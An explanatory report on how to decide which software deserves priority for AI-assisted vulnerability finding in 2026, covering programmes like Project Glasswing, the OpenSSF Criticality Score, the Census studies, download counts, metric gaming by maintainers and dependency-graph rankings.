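# Who Should Decide Which Software Is Critical Enough for Priority AI Protection

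## What makes software critical, and what is being rationed

Critical software is software whose failure or compromise would seriously harm the people and organisations that rely on it. Governments, open-source foundations and researchers have tried for years to identify it, mostly to decide where to spend money and whom to regulate. In 2026 it also became necessary to decide whose software should get help from AI first. AI models could by then find serious flaws faster than human experts, and the companies with the strongest models gave selected defenders first access, along with free computing time and some help with repairs. Methods for deciding who comes first include scores computed from public data, maps of which programs rely on which, legal categories, and the private judgment of company staff and officials.

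### How software is assembled

A modern program consists largely of other people's code. Programmers publish reusable pieces, called packages or libraries, in public collections such as PyPI (for the language Python) and npm (for JavaScript), and others build on them. A package that other software needs to work is called a dependency of that software. A tool called a package manager automatically fetches a program's dependencies, then their dependencies, and so on. *Software Supply Chain Security of Web3* (2025) points out that developers therefore often run code they have never reviewed, from people they have never vetted.

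*Exploring the SECURITY.md in the Dependency Chain* (2025) illustrates dependencies and dependents with a small example. Project A uses library B, and B uses library C. B is a direct dependency of A, and C is a transitive dependency, because A reaches it only through B. Project D uses A, and project E uses D, so E is a transitive dependent of A. A problem in any of A's dependencies could break A. Criticality is about A's dependents, because they suffer if A breaks.

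Dependency chains can be long. *PyPitfall* (2025) found one Python package with 117 dependencies across 23 levels. That is an extreme case, but *Software Supply Chain Smells* (2026) notes that even small projects may rely on hundreds of outside packages. Small packages can also matter. In 2016, the removal of left-pad, a package with eleven lines of code, broke thousands of projects.

Each package has at least one maintainer, a person, often unpaid, who reviews and accepts changes to the project. Maintainers spend part of their time on bugs, some of which are vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker could use to do something the software should prevent. An exploit is a working technique for using a vulnerability, and a patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about.

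One case in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the AI company's programme of early model access for selected defenders, illustrates all of these. An Anthropic model found a vulnerability in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit that would have let an attacker forge the certificates that browsers rely on to recognise a bank's website. The maintainers have since patched the vulnerability, but a patch protects a device only after somebody installs it, which often takes a long time. By convention, finders keep a flaw private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner, so that users have time to update.

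### Criticality, exposure, fragility and priority

Google's *Finding Critical Open Source Projects* (2020), which accompanied the release of an automated score for ranking open-source projects, defined criticality as "the influence and importance of a project". Influence is easier to measure than harm, but a popular library for drawing charts may influence thousands of programs and cause little harm when it fails. The more useful meaning of criticality is how much harm would follow if the software failed or were compromised, regardless of how likely that is. Google's engineers also conceded that one user's critical dependency may be entirely absent from another's systems, so any single ranking has to average over users with very different stakes.

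Exposure, the chance that somebody attacks, can be low for highly critical software and high for software that hardly matters. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cites research in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (2026) in which 3,769 of 253,912 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, about 1.5%, had confirmed exploitation. The true share is probably higher, since victims do not notice or report every attack. The figure also describes a period in which writing an exploit took scarce skill, so it is a shaky guide to what attackers will pick once that skill becomes common.

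A software project is fragile when it is poorly maintained, with too few people, no steady funding, and slow repairs. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning that AI coding tools leave maintainers with more code to check, at projects that often have no dependable income. A fragile project may still be unimportant, as thousands of abandoned packages are.

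*Hidden Amplifiers* (2026) keeps such dimensions apart by scoring a function $m$ in a package $p$ as the product of two factors. The first is a code-level risk $\varphi(m)$, which reflects how complex, central and reachable the function is within its package. The second, $\psi(p)$, is the number of packages that rely on $p$ directly or transitively. The paper multiplies the factors because a sum would assign risk even where one of them is zero. The product is zero for a complex function in a package that no other package relies on, and low for a trivial function in a very widely used package.

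The formula's $\varphi$ term describes the code but not the people who maintain it, so a well-written package with one exhausted volunteer looks safe. Its $\psi$ term counts only dependents in package collections, so a finished program that runs a hospital's ventilators would score zero, even though patients' lives depend on it.

Priority is the order in which defenders get help. It depends on criticality, exposure, fragility and whether the help would change anything. Suppose one library has a million dependents and a paid security team that already scans every release, while another has a hundred thousand dependents and a single volunteer. The first is more critical, but a week of expert help would probably prevent more harm at the second. Measurement can inform that choice, but someone still has to judge how much weight each factor deserves.

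### Systemic risk and its two routes

Some critical software can do only local harm. A custom program that controls one dam is critical to the valley below, but its failure would not spread further. Systemic risk is the risk that one failure spreads to many organisations that rely, directly or indirectly, on the same software. Definitions differ on how bad the result must be. *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts* (Welburn and Strong, 2021) describes risks that spread across interdependent systems, whereas *Systemic Cyber Risk* (Forscey, Bateman and colleagues, 2022) reserves the term for a single failure whose spreading effects end in catastrophe.

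Deloitte (2022) mentions two ways failure can spread. Many firms may rely on the same poorly maintained open-source projects, or on the same cloud company or provider of domain-name services, which translate web addresses into the numbers computers use.

Along the shared-component route, thousands of organisations each hold their own copy of a package, usually inside some other product. A flaw in the package is present in every copy. Usually nobody has a full list of who holds it, and each copy needs its own update. Along the market-concentration route, many customers depend on one supplier and all lose service if it fails. Geer, Jardine and Leverett, in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*, argue that concentration raises all three parts of the usual risk equation, which are threat, vulnerability and impact. Threat rises because an attacker gains more from breaking into a supplier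 with half the market, and impact rises because more customers suffer when the attack succeeds.

Pell, Burley and Siers (2026) acknowledge in *The guiding objective for addressing cyber risk* that concentration also has advantages. A dominant supplier can afford specialists, and one that runs its software as an online service can fix it for every customer at once, which a volunteer maintaining a shared package cannot do.

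Public package data cover much of the first route and almost none of the second, because commercial contracts are private. A ranking built only on package data will therefore miss the sort of supplier whose outage closes airports. The two routes also overlap, since dominant suppliers build on open-source components too. On both routes, a firm deciding how much to spend on security gives more weight to its own losses than to those its failure would cause elsewhere.

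### Why the order became urgent in 2026

For decades, the effort of finding flaws in old software gave it some protection. Zemlin (2026), in *Introducing Project Glasswing*, written for the Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, dates the weakening of that protection to a jump in models' coding ability in late 2025. Anthropic's April announcement of the programme, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists flaws that its Mythos Preview model then found. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it.

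Attackers can also use AI to find software flaws. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, expected a surge in incidents because long-tolerated flaws had become easy to find at scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". Horne added that developers had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. In early November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

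Secrecy also gives defenders less time than it used to. Open-source projects often agree on an embargo, during which the few people who know of a flaw prepare a fix in secret. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn small public clues into working exploits. If he is right, the organisations that hear last may be attacked before they can update, so being early in the queue matters more than before.

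### What is scarce

Early use of a restricted model is the most visible of the rationed goods, and its value is in dispute. Security writer Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do, in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). Anthropic cites contrary evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks, and Mozilla used it to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one Firefox release, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found two releases before. The Firefox comparison is loose, since the browser and the effort may both have differed. Anthropic acknowledges that generally available models already find large numbers of flaws, but claims that Mythos is better at finding the most sophisticated ones and at exploitation.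 The evidence for that narrower claim is fairly good. Anthropic's account also implies that defenders without early access can still find plenty to fix.

Over the year, rationing shifted towards access to less restrictive safeguards. Companies train and filter their public models to refuse certain security requests, because a defender's request to test an exploit looks much like a thief's. Approved users get fewer refusals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers. Defense Access, for work such as checking vulnerabilities and analysing malware, has a target review time of two days. Red Team Access, for authorised simulated attacks, allows up to 75 users per organisation, and reviews were overrunning their two-week target because of high demand. Specialized Access, for testing systems such as power grids, allows 25 users and has no target review time. OpenAI also limits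 its security model to approved users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

Free computing time comes as credits, which are prepaid use of a model. In April, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits and said Mythos Preview would later cost $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens. In August, its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a further $35 million for open-source security. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* includes $10 million. Credits cannot cover a volunteer's living expenses, and cash is much rarer. Anthropic's April package included $4 million in donations.

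The scarcest good is probably human triage, the work of checking which reported flaws are real and which need fixing first. On 2 November 2026 the public dashboard of Anthropic (2026) showed these totals:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
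| Known to be patched | 629 |

Reviewers had checked about one candidate in six. The reports include 3,225 that went to maintainers without outside review, sometimes at the maintainers' request. About one report in eight had led to a known patch, though the true share is higher if projects fix some bugs without announcing it. The 94% confirmation rate makes the process look somewhat better than it is, because it includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains. Schneier had complained in June that almost nothing was patched and that outsiders had to take the company's word for the data. The dashboard now includes a digital fingerprint of each finding, which anyone can check against the details once the disclosure period ends.

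Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely installed data-transfer tool curl, says that assessing one vulnerability report takes hours to days, and that better reports take longer. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) writes that the fix is usually quick once a flaw is confirmed. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. One response is to filter findings more strictly before reporting them. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Companies that repair their own code patch faster. Anthropic's business customers used a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes this pace largely to the customers not having to go through volunteers.

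When triaging findings, Anthropic decides which maintainers to contact first based on how severe the findings are and how much work the maintainers already have. Severity doesn't measure how critical the software is, so a severe flaw in a minor program can be reported before a moderate one in a widely used package.

### What any ranking has to settle

Methods for deciding what is critical assess different things. Google's score ranks open-source projects, *Hidden Amplifiers* ranks single functions, and Anthropic's verification programme approves organisations and individuals. Under Anthropic's programme, a bank's testing team can apply for any tier, but a volunteer who maintains a library in the bank's systems can get only the lowest tier when applying alone. Ranking products would give another order, with operating systems and browsers near the top and their components not ranked separately.

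Counts of project activity, dependency maps, legal definitions and confidential knowledge of a power grid all give partial evidence of which software is critical, each in a different way. There is also the question of who decides. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and the US government has had a role in early access since an executive order of June 2026.

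The last item is the right to challenge the result. An applicant whom Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days, and the company may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. A maintainer whose project was never considered has less recourse, because there is no refusal to contest.

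## Evidence from project activity and recorded use

The websites that host open-source projects publicly record almost everything developers do, including who changed which file, when a new version came out, and how long a bug report stayed open. Package collections log downloads, and companies that sell code scanners know which packages their customers' programs contain. These records are easy to collect, which is why many attempts to rank software start with them. They show how busy a project is or how widely people use it, but whoever builds the ranking has to infer how much harm a failure would cause.

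### How the Criticality Score works

The best-known ranking by project activity is the Criticality Score, the automated score that Google released in 2020. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, now maintains it. Each project gets a number from 0 to 1. Rob Pike, a Google engineer and co-creator of the programming language Go, devised the formula:

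$$C = \frac{1}{\sum_i \alpha_i}\sum_i \alpha_i\,\frac{\log(1+S_i)}{\log(1+\max(S_i,T_i))}$$

Each signal $S_i$ is one measured fact about the project, such as its number of contributors. The weight $\alpha_i$ sets how much that signal matters. The threshold $T_i$ is the value beyond which a higher signal no longer changes the score. The fraction turns each signal into a number between 0 and 1, and the score is the weighted average of those numbers.

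For contributors, the threshold is 5,000. A project with 3 contributors gets log(4)/log(5,001), about 0.16. A project with 1,000 gets log(1,001)/log(5,001), about 0.81, and any project with 5,000 or more gets 1. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from 10 contributors to 100 adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Contributors have a weight of 2 out of a total of 8.5, so the difference between 3 and 1,000 contributors changes the final score by about 0.15.

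OpenSSF's *Criticality Score* documentation lists ten signals for the current version. The table applies them to Kubernetes, OpenSSF's own example, which runs programs across many servers, and to an invented ten-year-old library that its only maintainer finished three years ago. The library is generously assumed to have the highest count of dependents that the formula recognises. Each signal's points are its weight multiplied by its fraction.

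| Signal | Weight | Threshold | Kubernetes | Points | Quiet library | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months since creation | 1 | 120 | 87 | 0.93 | 120 | 1.00 |
| Months since last update | −1 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 36 | −0.75 |
| Contributors | 2 | 5,000 | 3,999 | 1.95 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Contributors' organisations | 1 | 10 | 5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Commits per week | 1 | 1,000 | 97.2 | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
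| Releases in the last year | 0.5 | 26 | 70 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Issues closed in 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | 3,062 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| Issues updated in 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | 5,395 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Comments per issue | 1 | 15 | 5.5 | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |
| Dependents (mentions in commit messages) | 2 | 500,000 | 454,393 | 1.99 | 500,000 | 2.00 |

A commit is a recorded change to a project's code, and an issue is a public bug report or request. Kubernetes earns 8.42 points before rounding, and dividing by 8.5 gives the 0.991 that OpenSSF reports. The library earns 2.70 points and scores 0.32. Its score would be the same whether ten million or a hundred million systems relied on it, because it is already at the threshold for dependents. Its maintainer could add 0.09 by correcting a spelling mistake, since any commit resets the time since the last update to zero.

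OpenSSF penalises unmaintained projects because fewer people are likely to rely on them. That is probably true of most abandoned projects, but the penalty also lowers the rank of those that are both important and fragile. Frequent commits raise a project's score, partly because OpenSSF considers code that changes often more prone to vulnerabilities. That reason is about how likely a failure is, so the score does not measure criticality alone.

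The effect also shows up in real rankings. An older OpenSSF page, *Open Source Project Criticality Score*, lists the top-ranked Python projects. Home Assistant, which controls household lights and appliances, scored 0.872, ahead of NumPy, the numerical library that much of scientific Python relies on, at 0.857. NumPy had 25 times as many mentions in commit messages, but Home Assistant had twice as many contributors and had published 202 releases in a year to NumPy's 16. The gap in scores is tiny, but a ranking by harm would surely not put the two projects side by side.

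The lists are still far from random. Phoronix's *Open Source Security Foundation's Criticality Score 2.0 Debuts* lists the Linux kernel, OpenSSL, Git and curl among the most critical C projects, and few engineers would object to any of them. These projects are large and busy as well as important, so they score highly on a measure of activity.

### Counting mentions instead of dependents

Only one of the ten signals concerns reliance on the project. Programmers often name a library in the commit message when they move to a new version of it, and OpenSSF counts those mentions across public projects instead of counting dependents. The method works for C and C++, which lack the package collections that supply dependency data for other languages. But the documentation calls it "hack-ish", and Google described it at the start as a rough estimate.

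One project that updates a library every week produces about fifty mentions a year, while fifty projects that installed it once and never updated it may produce none. Companies' private code also produces none. Finished libraries are undercounted most, because they publish no new versions that would prompt a mention. In practice, the quiet library in the table would have perhaps a hundred mentions and score about 0.16.

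The logarithm then shrinks the remaining differences. The Linux Foundation explains the score using a sample project with nearly the same values as Kubernetes, except that it has 39,830 mentions instead of 454,393. That elevenfold difference changes the final score by 0.04, the same as the difference between no mentions and ten.

OpenSSF's 2023 release of version 2 changed how the software collects data but kept the default formula. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of criticality_score*, the developers rewrote the software in Go, separated signal collection from scoring and built a system that can process many projects at once. They also added data from deps.dev, a Google service that maps which packages depend on which. Users can now recalculate scores with their own weights, but by default the software still applies Pike's original weights to commit mentions, and the documentation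 still describes proper dependency data as planned for the near future.

The published lists cover only projects on GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, that have a minimum number of stars (users' public bookmarks). A library with too few stars gets no score, which is worse for it than a low score because people could at least notice if a score was too low.

Errors in the score are hard to spot because there is no correct ranking to check it against. Until release 2.0.4, the latest that Ecosyste.ms lists, the software looked back 2,160 days for issue activity instead of 90, probably because someone confused hours with days (90 days is 2,160 hours). In April 2023 a user asked on OpenSSF's *Issues* page how the metrics and the algorithm had been validated. It would help to know whether projects that received money because of their criticality later proved to have needed it. But *An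 Overview of Cyber Security Funding for Open Source Software* (2024) quotes OpenSSF's admission that its evaluation of the work it funded had been "largely anecdotal".

### Who uses the score

The Linux Foundation uses Criticality Score to help decide which projects appear in LFX Insights, its public dashboard of open-source projects. The Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index* explains that every project the foundation hosts is included. Other projects are chosen by Criticality Score, with a goal of covering the top 10,000, and staff then remove duplicates, pure documentation and copies of projects maintained elsewhere. The foundation calls the whole index critical, although its own projects did not have to reach a minimum score. It hopes the index will guide security reviews and funding.

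Google uses the score to allocate something closer to AI protection. Its free OSS-Fuzz service tests programs by fuzzing, which means feeding them huge numbers of malformed inputs until something breaks. Google's *OSS-Fuzz Reward Program Rules* offer up to $5,000 to people who connect a new project, and the team accepts projects based on criticality. A project can qualify with a score of at least 0.7, but use in critical infrastructure or a large user base can also count, so the quiet library could still be accepted if someone made the case for it. This is a sensible way to use a weak measure, because a high score speeds up acceptance but isn't required.

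Alpha-Omega, an OpenSSF project that pays for security work on important open-source software, started its selection by combining the score with a census of packages in company code.

One advantage of a public formula over private judgment is that outsiders can find its mistakes. The Linux Foundation's explanation includes a worked example that gives a score of 0.841. It divides by 9.5, but the listed weights add up to 8.5, so the correct score is 0.94. Dividing by 8.5 also reproduces OpenSSF's published score for Kubernetes. An error of 0.1 hardly matters for a project near the top, but it could put another project on the wrong side of a threshold such as 0.7. A maintainer who doubts an AI company's private judgment of a project has no calculation to check.

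### Scans of company code: Census II and Census III

Companies that scan software can find open-source packages inside the programs that businesses write for themselves, which public records don't cover. Their software composition analysis tools list the open-source packages in a program's files, usually so that the owner can check for known vulnerabilities and licence terms. Researchers at Harvard and the Linux Foundation obtained results from several vendors of these tools and ranked the packages that appeared most often.

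Census II, by Frank Nagle and colleagues, appeared in 2022. It used data that the vendors had collected in 2020, with more than half a million observations of packages in working applications at thousands of companies. Census III followed in December 2024, using more than 12 million observations collected from over 10,000 companies in 2023.

Census II converted each vendor's counts into z-scores, which express how many standard deviations a package lies above or below that vendor's average, and combined those. Adding up raw counts would have let the vendor with the most data determine the ranking. It presents the results as eight lists of 500 packages. npm packages have their own lists because JavaScript programs tend to use very many tiny packages, which would crowd out everything else. Some lists rank specific versions of packages, while others combine all versions. The lists also differ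 in whether they count only packages that a program uses directly or include those it reaches through other packages. The eight lists have 4,000 entries but only 1,833 distinct packages.

Census II and Census III both found that very few people write much of the most widely used code. In one Census II dataset, 136 developers wrote more than 80% of the lines added to the top 50 packages. Census III found that in 17% of the leading projects outside npm, a single developer made more than 80% of the year's commits. The Criticality Score would rate those projects lower for this, since the number of contributors is one of its two most heavily weighted signals, but relying on one developer is a reason to give a project higher priority for expert help.

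The researchers also found that companies keep using old versions of packages long after replacements appear, and that the industry lacks a common naming scheme for components. Vendors may record the same component under different names, which splits its count. Census III showed that rankings age quickly. Packages tied to particular cloud services and packages written in Rust, a newer language, had become more common since the previous census. Census III's own data were three years old by the end of 2026.

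The Census sample contains only companies that pay for code scanning. These companies are probably larger and more careful than average, and the sample leaves out small suppliers and local hospitals that have never bought a scanner. The vendors keep their customers' identities confidential, so outsiders cannot check how many banks, hospitals or power companies took part. The reports cover application libraries by design and leave out operating systems. They also count every application equally, whether it schedules meetings or calculates drug doses. Even with these limits, the Census is better evidence of reliance than commit activity, because it records packages found in programs that companies were running.

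### When the two methods disagree

The two approaches could still produce much the same list. To test this, Plate (2022) computed the Criticality Score for packages from Census II in *Apples and apples?*. Libraries.io, a public catalogue, gave a valid GitHub address for 1,342 of the 1,833 packages. The other 491, more than a quarter of the packages that companies used most, could not be scored.

The others averaged 0.45, and the lowest scored 0.02. In most languages they scored well below the 200 projects with the highest Criticality Scores, and few projects appeared in both groups. Ruby and Rust were exceptions, but their samples of 24 and 17 packages are too small to support much of a conclusion. If projects could enter OSS-Fuzz only by scoring at least 0.7, the average Census package would not have qualified.

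Plate suggests several reasons for the small overlap. Many top-scoring Java and JavaScript projects are finished programs that never appear in the package collections, so the Census could not list them. Scanned applications are often years old and contain packages that programmers chose when development began. The score's count of dependents also cannot include proprietary programs, which the Census was designed to examine. The small overlap therefore partly reflects a comparison of projects with packages, and it doesn't prove that either list is wrong.

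A low Criticality Score is poor evidence that few people use a piece of software, while a high Census rank is good evidence that many companies do, so the Census deserves more weight when the two disagree about a library. A project with a high Criticality Score that doesn't appear in the Census is most likely a program rather than a component, and someone has to look at who runs it.

The same study used the Census packages to test a way of measuring how well maintainers protect their code. OpenSSF runs a badge programme in which maintainers fill in a form about their own security practices. In October 2022, only 47 projects behind 1,413 Census packages were taking part, and many had not updated their answers recently. Plate thinks many maintainers have no time for the form. OpenSSF's Scorecard, which automatically rates projects from 0 to 10 using public information, could cover far more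 of them. The average rating had risen from 4.3 to 5.3, mostly since September 2021.

Requiring an application form for AI tools will probably exclude the same people. *An Overview of Cyber Security Funding for Open Source Software* raises a related concern that some critical projects may have gone without grants because their maintainers had never heard of the funds.

### Download counts

Download counts, which every large package collection can report, seem to measure use more directly, but they include automated downloads. npm's *numeric precision matters* (2014) explains that the count rises by one each time a server successfully delivers a package file. The total includes downloads by mirrors, which are copies of the collection kept elsewhere, by robots that fetch every package to analyse it, and by build servers, which automatically assemble and test a program whenever somebody changes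 it.

Many build servers start from an empty temporary environment each time, so they fetch every package again. A team that makes 200 changes in a day could generate 200 downloads of each dependency. Another team with a cache, a local store of packages it has already fetched, might generate one, even though both rely on the software equally. Download counts can therefore be far too high or far too low, depending on how a company has set up its machines. npm told package authors to treat the count as a rough indication of popularity and never as a number of users.

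Automation has grown greatly since then. The main package collections will serve more than 10 trillion downloads in 2026, according to OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026), and AI coding agents add to the load. In an earlier joint statement, reported in LWN's *Open Infrastructure is Not Free*, the collections' operators blamed the load on automated builds, large-scale dependency scanners and temporary environments. Security scanning therefore raises the download counts of the packages it inspects.

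A small number of organisations cause much of this traffic. Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, the main collection for Java, reported in *Maven Central and the Tragedy of the Commons* (2024) that 1% of internet addresses consumed 83% of the collection's bandwidth, and that many of those addresses belonged to some of the world's largest companies. It has begun to block the heaviest users temporarily, and in its guidance, *429 Too Many Requests and Maven Central consumption limits*, it tells them to keep local copies. If they comply, some Java packages will lose a large share of their downloads but none of their users, and anyone who ranks packages by download trend will mistake the fall for a decline in use.

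Researchers can partly clean the download data. PyPI logs which installer requested each file, and *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), a study of whether visible popularity attracts downloads, uses those logs to remove known bots and mirrors. This filter catches mirrors, which identify themselves, but mostly misses build servers that run the ordinary installer. The study also compares medians because the averages vary so widely.

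Even a clean download count would measure how often people fetch a package, not how many copies are running. A stable library that thousands of companies installed years ago may have few recent downloads. Downloads are most useful for coarse comparisons within one collection. If one Python package has a thousand times the downloads of another, the first almost certainly has more users. A twofold difference means little, and so does a comparison between languages whose programmers build software in different ways.

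### What happens when the numbers are worth money

These public counts become less reliable once somebody can profit from raising them. *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* (Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues, 2025) examines how hard it would be for a dishonest maintainer to fake each component of four combined measures, including the Criticality Score. Commit histories are easy to fake because GitHub displays whatever history a maintainer uploads. Maintainers can also open and close issues automatically, and many honest projects already do. For example, React, a widely used JavaScript library, has a bot that closes stale issues, which raises its Criticality Score because the score counts closed issues.

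Ready-made tools can inflate npm download counts. Measures that each account can raise only by one, such as GitHub stars, take more effort to fake, but the researchers cite a price of €0.08 for a star that GitHub is likely to remove within a month and €0.80 for one that lasts. Every ingredient they could measure could be faked with moderate effort at most.

Swierzy and colleagues also found people inflating dependent counts on npm. A scheme called tea promises to pay maintainers in proportion to their projects' impact, which it calculates with a measure related to PageRank that ranks a package higher when important packages depend on it. The researchers looked for npm packages that existed only to declare a dependency on somebody's project. They counted 71,710, about 2% of all packages publicly listed on npm, and found no mistakes when they manually checked 100 at random. Of the 1,000 npm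 packages with the most direct dependents, 532 were in this suspect set. When the researchers also counted transitive dependents, none of the top 1,000 were.

People have had little reason to manipulate the Criticality Score so far because little of value has been at stake. If model credits or early access to a stronger model depended on it, the incentive to cheat would resemble the one tea created. Commit mentions look at least as easy to fake as dependencies, since anyone can write any commit message in their own project.

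The researchers' suggested remedies all make cheating harder without ending it. Assessors can look at how a measure developed over years, because that history is difficult to forge afterwards. Mismatches, such as thousands of dependents but hardly any downloads, are suspicious. Assessors can also start from projects they already trust and check whether those rely on the candidate. For important decisions, Swierzy and colleagues prefer that people examine each project. That is feasible for a shortlist of a few hundred, and the public numbers may be good enough to draw up most of that list.

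### Software without public records

Proprietary software, which its owner sells or uses without publishing the code, has no public commits or issues, so it has no Criticality Score. A hospital's records system and an airline's booking system are therefore absent from the lists. The Census covers the open-source packages inside such products but does not rank the products themselves. It can also undercount how widely a component is used, because a supplier that scans its product once contributes one set of observations, however many customers it has.

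Use is also hard to measure for embedded software, which runs inside devices such as routers, cars and medical equipment. A manufacturer may download a library once, build it into a device's permanent software and sell a million units, but the package collection records only one download. The manufacturer's commit messages are private, and its engineers may have copied the library's files into their own code, where a scanner that looks for package names would miss them. Such counts understate the reach of components like wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of devices.

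Industrial software, such as the programs that control pumps, turbines and chemical plants, would rank low even if its makers published everything. A controller might run in only fifty water plants, too few to register in any count of users or downloads. Open source software can have the same problem. *An Overview of Cyber Security Funding for Open Source Software* gives the example of programs that implement DNS, the internet's system of names, and BGP, the protocol networks use to exchange routes for traffic. The internet cannot work without them, but they may be less popular than many projects with large user bases.

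Some of these gaps are easier to close than others. A separate project, also called *Criticality Score* (2024), adds dependents within Linux distributions such as Debian, which bundle thousands of programs into operating systems. That should raise the ranking of system libraries that activity measures undervalue. The original software also lets an organisation add its own usage data, so a power company could rank the open-source projects that matter to it. Device makers know how many units they have sold and usually which libraries those units contain, but they rarely publish either, and neither a foundation nor an AI company can compel them to.

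## Evidence from dependency graphs

Package collections also publish each package's dependencies, the other packages it needs in order to work, which maintainers list in a small file for the package manager. Anyone who gathers these files can draw a dependency graph, in which points represent packages and arrows show which packages rely on which. The graph is more direct evidence of criticality than commits or downloads, because it shows which packages might stop working if a given one broke. Several methods can turn the graph into a ranking, and they can disagree even on a very small graph.

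### Four measures on one small graph

Suppose four apps depend on a framework F, and F depends on a small library L. Three other apps depend on a utility U. Nothing depends on the apps.

| Package | Direct dependents | All dependents, direct and transitive | PageRank (an app = 1) | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 4 | 4 | 4.40 | 4 |
| U | 3 | 3 | 3.55 | 0 |
| L | 1 | 5 | 4.74 | 0 |

Counting only direct dependents ranks F first and L last. But if L breaks, F and the four apps break too, so counting transitive dependents as well moves L to the top with five. The difference can be large in practice. *Identifying Critical Projects via PageRank and Truck Factor* (Pfeiffer, 2021) found that only 1,038 packages on Maven Central, the main Java collection, depended directly on the testing library hamcrest-core, or about 0.5% of the collection. Including dependents up to three steps away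 raised the share to 34%.

A full count treats a package ten steps away like one that is next door. PageRank, which Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, reduces the influence of distant packages:

$$PR(v) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d\sum_{u \to v}\frac{PR(u)}{k(u)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of packages, the sum runs over every package $u$ that depends on $v$, and $k(u)$ is the number of dependencies $u$ has. The damping factor $d$ is usually 0.85. Every package gets the same small base score, then passes 85% of its total score to its dependencies in equal shares.

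An app has no dependents, so it gets only the basic score, which is 1 in the table. F gets 1 + 0.85 × 4 = 4.40. L has only one dependent, F, so it gets 1 + 0.85 × 4.40 = 4.74. U gets 1 + 0.85 × 3 = 3.55.

L leads only if the damping factor is high enough. At any value below 0.75, F would come first, and nobody chose 0.85 with software failures in mind. Splitting a package's score equally among its dependencies causes a bigger problem. If F also needed a second library, it would split its score between the two, and L would drop to 2.87, behind U, even though the same five packages would still break without L. Splitting makes sense for a person reading a web page, who can click only one link at a time, but a program usually needs all its dependencies at once.

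Betweenness measures how often a package lies on the shortest route between two others:

$$C_B(v) = \sum_{s \neq v \neq t}\frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

For each pair of packages $s$ and $t$, $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest routes from $s$ to $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is how many of them pass through $v$. In the example, the only routes with a package in the middle run from the four apps through F to L, so F scores 4 and everything else scores 0. A package that depends on nothing always scores 0, however many others need it, so betweenness is a poor measure of the importance of libraries at the bottom of the graph. It does show where somebody could stop a problem from spreading. If F's maintainers replaced L with a safer library, they would protect all four apps.

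Unlike these measures, the truck factor reflects who maintains the code. It is the smallest number of developers whose departure would put a project in serious trouble, so a project with a truck factor of one relies on a single person. Because it measures only fragility, researchers combine it with a measure of position in the graph. One person may also maintain several packages. *Small World with High Risks*, a 2019 study of the JavaScript package collection npm, defines maintainer reach as the set of packages that rely on any of one maintainer's packages. If one volunteer maintained both L and U, that person's stolen password would put the other eight packages in the example at risk.

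### Rankings of real collections

Pfeiffer proposed that PageRank and truck factor together would identify critical projects better than the Criticality Score. The study computed PageRank for packages in five collections, then truck factor for the 100 highest-ranked packages in each. A program calculated truck factor by assigning each file to the developer who had added the most lines to it, then counting how many developers it took to cover half the files. Of the 25 packages that topped the five lists, 13 had a truck factor of one.

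Among 92 projects, PageRank and the Criticality Score were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.03 (1 means two lists have the same order, and about 0 means their orders have no relationship). The truck factor and the Criticality Score had a correlation of 0.54, so projects that relied on fewer people tended to get lower scores. For example, idna, which handles internet addresses in non-Latin scripts, ranked 14th by PageRank on PyPI, the Python collection, and had one core developer, but its Criticality Score was a middling 0.48.

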